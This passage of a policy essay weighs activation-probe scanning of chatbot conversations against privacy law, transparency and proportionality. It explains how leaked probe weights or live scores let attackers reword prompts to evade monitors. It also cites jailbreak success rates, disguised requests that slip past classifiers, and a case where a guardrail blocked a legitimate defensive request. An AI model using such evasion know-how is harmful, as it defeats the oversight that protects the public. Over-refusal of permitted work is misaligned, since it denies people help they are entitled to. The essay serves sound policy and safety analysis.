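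If Article 22 does apply, the person can ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court said the explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Sending someone a probe's 103,680 weights would therefore not meet the requirement, but telling them "your question about muscle weakness resembled requests for nerve agents" might.

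EU users also have a right, independent of Article 22, to a copy of their personal data, which includes any score stored under their name. Companies can withhold some details to protect trade secrets or other people's rights. Christakis reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that safety scores can be kept for seven years, so a company may still hold some when a user asks. It isn't public whether these include probe scores.

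Users also need to hear about a decision before they can challenge it. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify people of its reasons for acting against them. The DSA requires hosting services to give a statement of reasons in most cases, and the statement must mention any use of automated detection. OpenAI's wording covers users everywhere, so the company may do more in Europe than it promises.

A case in Brazil shows why an accused person needs to see what a company sent. Police arrested a 36-year-old man and accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. According to press reports that Rijo summarises, OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.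 If so, investigators couldn't see what had prompted his words, and neither side could judge them properly.

Christakis proposes telling users when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, or giving them a log of who has had access. A warning would help someone who really was planning an attack, so there is good reason to delay it, perhaps until the police have finished. But that risk does not justify never telling a user whom the reviewer quickly cleared.

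### What secrecy protects

The usual argument for saying little is that published details help people evade the scan. For a linear probe, the argument has a precise form. If a message has raw score $z$ and the threshold is $\tau$, the smallest change in the activations that avoids a flag has length

$$d = \frac{z - \tau}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

and points directly against the weights $w$. Someone who has the weights can look for rewordings that push the activations in that direction.

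An outsider who has a probe's weights also needs the model's activations to run it, and users of a closed model never see them. Publishing the weights of a probe on Claude or Gemini would therefore help an outsider much less than publishing a text classifier, which anyone could run on their own computer. The probe's weights would become useful if someone stole the model, and they are useful from the start if the model is free to download. Keeping them secret is sensible, though less essential than it first seems.

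Showing users a live score would be far more dangerous, because an attacker could change one word at a time and keep each change that lowered the score.

Most of what the public needs to know is of little use to attackers:

| Fact | Value to an attacker | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| A live score for each message | High | Low |
| Weights and exact threshold | High for a downloadable model, lower for a closed one | Low |
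| Training examples | High, since they hint at what the developers missed | Moderate |
| Gaps in coverage | High until the company closes them | High |
| Standard for calling the police | Some | High |
| List of detection targets | Low | High |
| False-positive rates for each target | Low | High |
| How long the company keeps scores | Very low | High |
| Number and outcome of referrals | Very low | High |

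The standard for calling the police is the hardest one to disclose, because someone who knows that imminence matters could avoid mentioning dates. OpenAI's flexible wording partly addresses this, and a careful attacker could keep their plans away from the chatbot anyway.

When to disclose a gap in screening depends on whether the gap is still open. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biological weapons filters hadn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. Announcing the gap while it was open would have been reckless. Disclosing it afterwards gave attackers little, and the public learned that the screening had been less complete than they might have assumed.

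Companies already publish facts that are more useful to attackers than error rates would be. *AI safety at the frontier* notes that Google's researchers reported that existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) still beat every method they tested more than 1% of the time. If a company can publish that figure, it is hard to see why it can't also publish how often it wrongly bans legitimate users, such as chemists.

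SB 53 has a workable rule for the remaining secrets. A company can remove details from its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

### Proofs that keep the probe secret

Cryptography can let outsiders check some claims about a secret probe. The simplest tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope:

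1. The provider takes the probe's weights $w$, bias $b$ and threshold $\tau$, adds a long random number $r$, and computes a cryptographic hash, $c = H(w, b, \tau, r)$. Unlike a perceptual hash, this changes completely if any input changes at all.
2. It publishes $c$, with the date and the detection target, in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
3. Months later, it shows $w$, $b$, $\tau$ and $r$ to an auditor in confidence.
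4. The auditor recomputes the hash. If it matches, this is the probe that the provider committed to.

The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The provider can't practically find a different probe with the same hash, so it can't swap in a more innocuous one before the audit.

However, the provider could commit to one probe and run another, or run ten more that it never logged. Attestation can reveal this if the scan runs in an enclave whose measurement includes the hash of every probe, because adding a secret probe would then change the measurement. Ordinary servers offer users no equivalent check. Tetali argues that methods like attestation give stronger, auditable guarantees than policy alone. That seems right, provided the measurement covers everything that affects the scan. Trail of Bits found a flaw in WhatsApp's system that arose from an incomplete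 measurement.

As another check, the provider could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, to prove that a disputed score came from the committed weights. For a linear probe, this means proving about 100,000 multiplications, which is manageable. Proving that the language model produced those activations would involve billions of operations per token, so the user would probably have to trust the provider about the activations.

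#### What works for hash lists

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed proofs for scanners like Apple's, where the target list has to stay secret. They provide three:

- Outside groups can certify the list, and anyone can check that the scanner uses the certified version.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A campaigner could ask about a photo of a protest and get an answer without seeing any other entry.
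- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged their content, even if the operator would prefer not to tell them.

The paper acknowledges that technology alone can't settle whether such a scanner deserves trust. For example, outside groups can certify a bad list. Still, the proofs would have answered part of the criticism Apple received.

The guarantee of eventual notification would suit activation scanning because it allows a delay for investigations without letting the company decide whether users are ever told. Certification could also work, with outside groups approving a probe before the provider runs it. The proof about lawful content is much harder to adapt.

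A hash list is finite, and whether a photo is on it has a definite answer that stays the same unless someone changes the list. A linear probe divides a 103,680-dimensional space in two, and every possible conversation falls somewhere in that space. The provider could prove that one conversation about a protest scores below the threshold, but the proof wouldn't cover the same conversation with a different last sentence.

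If the provider updates the language model, the same words produce different activations, so a probe with unchanged weights may respond to something new. The provider would therefore have to commit to the model as well as the probe. It would also have to retrain the probe after many updates, so a change in the log wouldn't necessarily mean that the provider had changed what the probe is meant to detect.

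The best available substitute is testing. Suppose civil liberties groups write 3,000 varied conversations about organising a union, and the provider runs them through the committed probe. If none is flagged, the groups can be 95% confident that the true flag rate for conversations like these is below about $3/3{,}000$, or 0.1%. Measuring overall error takes a larger sample. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 100,000 innocent conversations would produce about 50 flags, but chance alone could easily make it 36 or 64.

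Such tests could expose a probe that flags a whole category of lawful speech. They would probably miss one trained to recognise a single dissident, for the same reason that auditors could miss the hidden face in Jain and colleagues' image scanner.

### Assessors inside the companies

The law rarely lets outsiders inspect how AI companies monitor their users. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data, and scanning millions of intimate conversations surely qualifies, but the company doesn't have to publish the assessment. The DSA requires yearly independent audits only of services that the European Commission designates as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic's own figure for the six months to October 2025 was well below that. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors for catastrophic risks, but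 it doesn't require an audit of how they monitor users.

Companies have begun to give outside assessors access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI has set rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

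It isn't clear that either arrangement covers the monitoring of users. OpenAI's assessors will look at "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". The monitoring systems could include the probes that score customers' chats, but the phrase could also refer to the large system OpenAI runs to catch its own AI agents misbehaving, which is closer to what these organisations usually study. "Safeguards" probably includes misuse classifiers, but assessors normally test whether safeguards let dangerous requests through. Neither company has publicly asked anyone to check how many innocent users it flags, whether it deletes their scores, or whether it has quietly added a target.

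Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners represent the state and check the bank against published rules. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and there are no detailed rules on scanning users' conversations for METR to check the company against.

The assessors could still do this work if the companies gave them a wider remit. Transluce and Goodfire specialise in studying the insides of models, so they could investigate what a probe actually responds to. They would need a complete list of the probes in use, records of deletions, and a sample of flagged conversations with names removed. The sample raises a privacy problem, because more strangers would read private chats. Starting with artificial conversations, or with those of users who had volunteered, would reduce this problem.

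The GDPR lets European data protection authorities demand access to a company's premises, equipment and personal data, so they could already ask for the list of probes.

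## Whether the safety benefit justifies the intrusion

Even if a provider tells users about its probes, hears their appeals and lets auditors in, the scanning might do too little good to justify the intrusion. The sixth premise against client-side scanning is that determined offenders can evade the scan, so the benefit is small.

Human rights law weighs an intrusion against its benefit with the proportionality test. The UK Supreme Court set out a widely used version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). It has four steps:

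1. Aim: the measure must pursue a goal important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Effect: it must actually help to achieve that goal.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would do the job about as well.
4. Fair balance: the benefit must outweigh the harm to the people affected.

A measure has to pass all four parts of the proportionality test. In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with one Iranian bank because it was worried about Iran's nuclear programme. The court quashed the order, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem that comparable banks shared. Scanning one company's chatbot but not similar models invites much the same objection.

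The test binds governments, so it would apply to a law requiring scanning but not directly to a company that chooses to scan. Such a company should still be able to answer the same questions.

### The aim: documented cyber harm and forecast biological harm

The evidence of serious misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Starting on 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. Within about three weeks, the agents had broken into more than 100 of them, including one belonging to the farm equipment maker Deere. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports that the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The tokens cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in. The known damage is modest so far. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive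 information, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took overall.

Security companies call October 2026 "Black October". Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. The survey is weaker evidence of how much of the rise AI caused. Some firms compared October with the year before and others with the rest of 2026, and a firm that arrives after a break-in may not be able to tell what software the attacker used.

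Providers can see more of this misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations, targeted more than 20 organisations, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein accept that better detection may explain some of the rise, and the risk scale is Anthropic's own. Most of these users (69%) wanted help building tools such as malware, while 6.5% used Claude to move around inside a network they had already entered.

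Governments also take the threat seriously. According to de Mello Barreto, the FBI had warned by early 2025 that criminals were using AI to hack financial networks. Reuters reports that European governments took websites offline on 21 October 2026 after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in the programming language PHP. Criminals can use similar tools.

Anthropic describes five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could support a weapons programme. In one, a grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work to be done at a military research institute. In another, Claude took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Both projects could also lead to vaccines or treatments. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and says the cases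 aren't evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse.

A probe for cyber misuse responds to harm that is already happening, whereas a probe for biological weapons rests on a forecast. A forecast can justify a precaution if the possible harm is as terrible as a pandemic. But if forecasts alone were enough, a company could justify scanning for almost anything. It should therefore have to keep the target narrow and say what evidence would change its mind.

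### The effect: what scanning adds when free models exist

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published, and run it on a private computer where no provider scans anything. If these models were as good as closed ones, scanning would stop only careless offenders.

Open-weight models are currently some months behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. The gap may be wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index of the research group Epoch AI, matches the scores of the best proprietary models from six to seven months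 earlier.

How much such a delay is worth depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose a new AI capability does harm at a steady rate from the day offenders get it until defences catch up, $D$ months after the capability first appears. If scanning keeps it from offenders until open-weight models catch up after $L$ months, the share of the harm it prevents is at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{D}\right)$$

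| Time defenders need | Harm prevented with a 3-month lag | Harm prevented with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |
| 1 year | 25% | 54% |
| 5 years | 5% | 11% |

These are upper limits, because they assume that every closed model has a scanner and that no offender gets past it. Still, the delay looks quite valuable against cyberattacks, because a software company can often fix a flaw within months, particularly if it has the better model to search with. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years, so a few months' delay prevents a smaller share of the harm from biological weapons, though the harm itself could be far larger. Each new generation of closed models also brings a new delay as long as open models stay behind, but they may catch up. Anthropic says that since February it has disrupted covert attempts by seven more Chinese labs to train their own models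 on Claude's answers, which would shorten the lag if they succeeded.

Some offenders switch to other models. The chikungunya application came through a reselling platform that disguised its users' location, and its developers later built a feature to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher planning to adapt bird flu to mammals could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The classifiers evidently made a difference, though the research continued.

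Other evidence suggests that free models aren't yet a full substitute. The people in Anthropic's cases used resellers and false identities to reach Claude when they could have downloaded a model. A Georgetown analyst interviewed in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) said that open-weight models are cheaper but can be harder to set up. The hacker with the $5,000 campaign apparently used both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. If so, Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop the agents before they had broken into scores of sites. A researcher at a security company found the campaign because the hacker had left the controlling software exposed on the web.

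Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have strict cyber safeguards, between December 2025 and August 2026. This is consistent with safeguards pushing offenders towards weaker models, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

Offenders can also stay on a closed model and disguise their requests, for instance by splitting a question into harmless-looking pieces of computer code. This can make the model much worse at the task. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions, it normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two such disguises. An attacker who gets past the scan this way may get less useful help than a free model would give. The large difference between the two disguised scores is worrying, though, because somebody may find a disguise that barely reduces the model's performance.

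Scanning can also make defence harder. When an AI agent attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company first sought help from a closed model that was better than the one it ended up using, but the closed model's guardrails blocked the request. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

The sixth premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about activation scanning. A probe gives defenders time if the model is well ahead of any free one, but if a free model is already as good, the probe mostly catches people who don't know that or don't bother to switch.

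### Necessity: what else a provider could do

A probe fails the third step if something less intrusive would protect people about as well. The main alternatives differ in who sees the conversation and what the provider has to keep:

| Measure | Who or what reads the conversation | What the provider must store | Main loss of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then a text classifier | A probe scores every chat; a second model reads a small share | Nothing, if it only blocks | Misuse spread over many chats |
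| Text classifiers on all traffic | A second model reads every chat | Nothing, if it only blocks | Similar, and slower or less frequent checks |
| Human sampling | Staff read a random few | The sampled chats, for a while | Nearly all misuse |
| Long retention | Nobody at first; investigators or courts later | Every chat | Any chance to stop an answer |
| Identity checks | Nobody, but someone examines users' documents | Identity records | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts |
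| Training the model to refuse | Only the model itself | Nothing | Requests that trick the model |

Training the model to refuse is the most private option, and providers should do it anyway, but it isn't enough by itself. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that could adjust its approach after each refusal. Allowed 256 queries per task, it got Reflection AI's Beam model to comply with 84 of 100 harmful cyber tasks. When they replayed a different set of attacks with their probe running, and counted every flagged attack as blocked, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that a probe catches much of what a model's refusals miss.

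Having staff read a random sample of conversations is easy to reject as a way to find misuse. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and staff read one in every 10,000. They would read 10,000 private conversations a day and find a harmful one about every ten days.

Long retention is more intrusive than a probe, but it can catch misuse that a probe can't. Anthropic discovered a network of dating apps that had used more than 4,700 Claude personas to deceive at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, so scoring exchanges one at a time would probably have missed the fraud. Anthropic wants to retain enough data to see such patterns, and complains that the chikungunya platform hid its content by using a service with zero data retention. These cases support keeping some data to detect fraud and organised evasion, but they don't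 show that a provider must keep every farm worker's medical questions in order to refuse to explain nerve agents.

Identity checks are the most serious alternative to scanning activations. A provider could limit its models' riskiest biological abilities to scientists whose employer and purpose it has verified. Anthropic now thinks this is the only safe way to offer them, because classifiers can't reliably detect intent in highly technical work. Its own classifier let the smallpox-family application through. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wants such models limited to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

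However, a provider that offers a single model to everyone still has to recognise which questions require a verified account, and a probe or text classifier is the obvious way to do so. Guru and colleagues describe this combination for cyber work, in which Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited requests and sends ambiguous ones through a programme for verified defenders. The alternative is to train a separate public model without the dangerous abilities, which would need less scanning but could also lose a lot of ordinary science. Identity checks also intrude on privacy, and they exclude people such as independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. Stolen credentials can also defeat them. One group in Anthropic's report worked for about three weeks through an access key stolen from a victim, so any identity check would have applied to the victim rather than the group.

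Text classifiers protect about as well as probes, and probes have only a fairly small privacy advantage over them. In a cascade like Anthropic's, about 94 or 95 chats in 100 get a score and nothing more. That is a persuasive reason to prefer probes to storing chats or having people read a sample of them, but a text classifier can also score a chat without storing it. It does, however, require a second language model, perhaps on another company's servers, to process the words.

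Critics can reply that probes are more private per conversation but may be more intrusive in total. If a probe is half as intrusive as a text classifier but runs on all traffic instead of the riskiest 5%, the total intrusion is ten times as great. People may also come to see scanning every conversation as normal, which would make it harder to argue for an unscanned service later. Both sides have a point. The third step can settle part of the dispute because necessity applies to coverage as well as to method, so a provider shouldn't scan a conversation merely because scanning it is free.

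The lag in open-weight models suggests a limit on coverage. A provider could run its weapons and cyber probes only on models that are ahead of the best open-weight ones in the capability each probe targets, and switch them off when the open-weight models catch up. This would lose some protection, since many people would rather use a familiar app than set up their own model. To keep scanning after that point, the provider would have to show that catching those people justified scanning everyone else, which providers don't currently have to do.

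### The balance: a weapons probe that only blocks

Suppose a provider runs a chemical and biological weapons probe on its best model. When the probe flags an exchange, a text classifier checks it and may block the answer. The system then deletes the scores, and nobody at the company learns who asked.

Preventing mass killing is a legitimate aim, even though the evidence for the threat is mostly forecasts. A probe that scans activations should stop novices and slow others down until a freely available model catches up, but it will miss experts whose work looks like normal science. If the system stores no data and the model is more capable than freely available ones, the probe also seems necessary, because models' own refusals often fail.

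The fair balance depends on what the wrongful refusals cost. Suppose nearly all of the roughly 18 million flags a year estimated earlier for a large service are wrongful refusals. If each wastes five minutes, users lose about 1.5 million hours, or 174 years. Now suppose the feared attack would kill 10,000 people with 40 years left to live on average, a loss of 400,000 years. Counting a wasted hour as equal to an hour of lost life, the probe breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by

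$$\frac{174}{400{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}300}$$

If the average refusal wastes an hour instead, because chemists lose more time than other people, the required reduction is about one in 190. Nobody knows whether a weapons probe achieves either figure. One in 2,300 seems plausible for a popular and highly capable model, but one in 190 would be hard to achieve, so the provider has a strong reason to keep refusals of real scientists rare.

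Some people will object to being scored even if the benefits outweigh the harms, because the loss of a right can't be measured only in lost time. But a refusal does the farm worker little harm, and no record of it is linked to him. The safety benefit of a weapons probe with these limits probably justifies the intrusion.

### The balance: a violence probe that feeds police referrals

Suppose the same provider trains another probe of the same design to detect threats of violence, and automatically sends the police the name and conversation of anyone who scores above the threshold.

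There is better evidence for this probe's aim. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI had noticed the killer's account months before.

The second step is harder to justify. Somebody planning a shooting doesn't need a model that is three or six months ahead of the free ones. They can describe violent fantasies to an old open-weight model or write them in a notebook. The delay that gives a weapons probe most of its value is therefore worth almost nothing here, and the benefit has to come from the police reaching a dangerous person in time. The Florida man's alleged plan to kill his ex-girlfriend suggests that this can happen. But nobody has published how often referrals prevent violence, and people who learn that their chats may go to the police can stop writing them. The most calculating would probably stop first, but some distressed people would stop too, and the chatbot could no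 longer direct them to help.

Automatically referring every flag to the police fails the third step because the provider has less intrusive options. It could refuse tactical advice, show the user a crisis line, and have a person read the conversation before anyone calls the police. It could also report only credible threats against a specific person. Human review would probably make the referrals more useful too, since officers have limited time.

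The safety benefit also fails to outweigh the harm, mainly because of what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. In the earlier illustration, even careful reviewers who read every flag made 500 false accusations alongside 855 correct ones. If the weapons probe wrongly refused 500 people, they would lose about 42 hours in total, at five minutes each, whereas 500 false reports could send armed police to 500 homes. Automatic referral would produce far more than 500 false reports.

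A narrower version might be acceptable if it had human review, a published standard for calling the police, delayed notice to the user, and limits like de Mello Barreto's on what the police may do with the conversation. Even then, justifying the intrusion would depend on a benefit that nobody has yet measured.

### Swapping the consequences

The two probes could have the same architecture and run on the same activations, but swapping what happens after a flag would largely reverse the verdicts. A violence probe that only displayed the number of a crisis line would be easy to justify, since a mistaken flag takes a few seconds of the user's time. A weapons probe that automatically sent names to the police would not be justified, because most of its flags would be on chemists, students and people like the farm worker.

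Deleting everything after a block gives up some protection. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya platform because its staff investigated after the classifier had blocked the grant application. That led them to the resellers, and they warned other labs and government authorities. If a probe had only blocked the request, the company would have learned nothing and the operator could have tried again. A provider could recover some of this protection by keeping flags briefly and letting staff examine accounts that keep asking for clearly prohibited help. But it would then be storing suspicions about named people and reading their chats. It would have to put that system through the four steps separately, because the verdict on a probe that keeps no records wouldn't apply.
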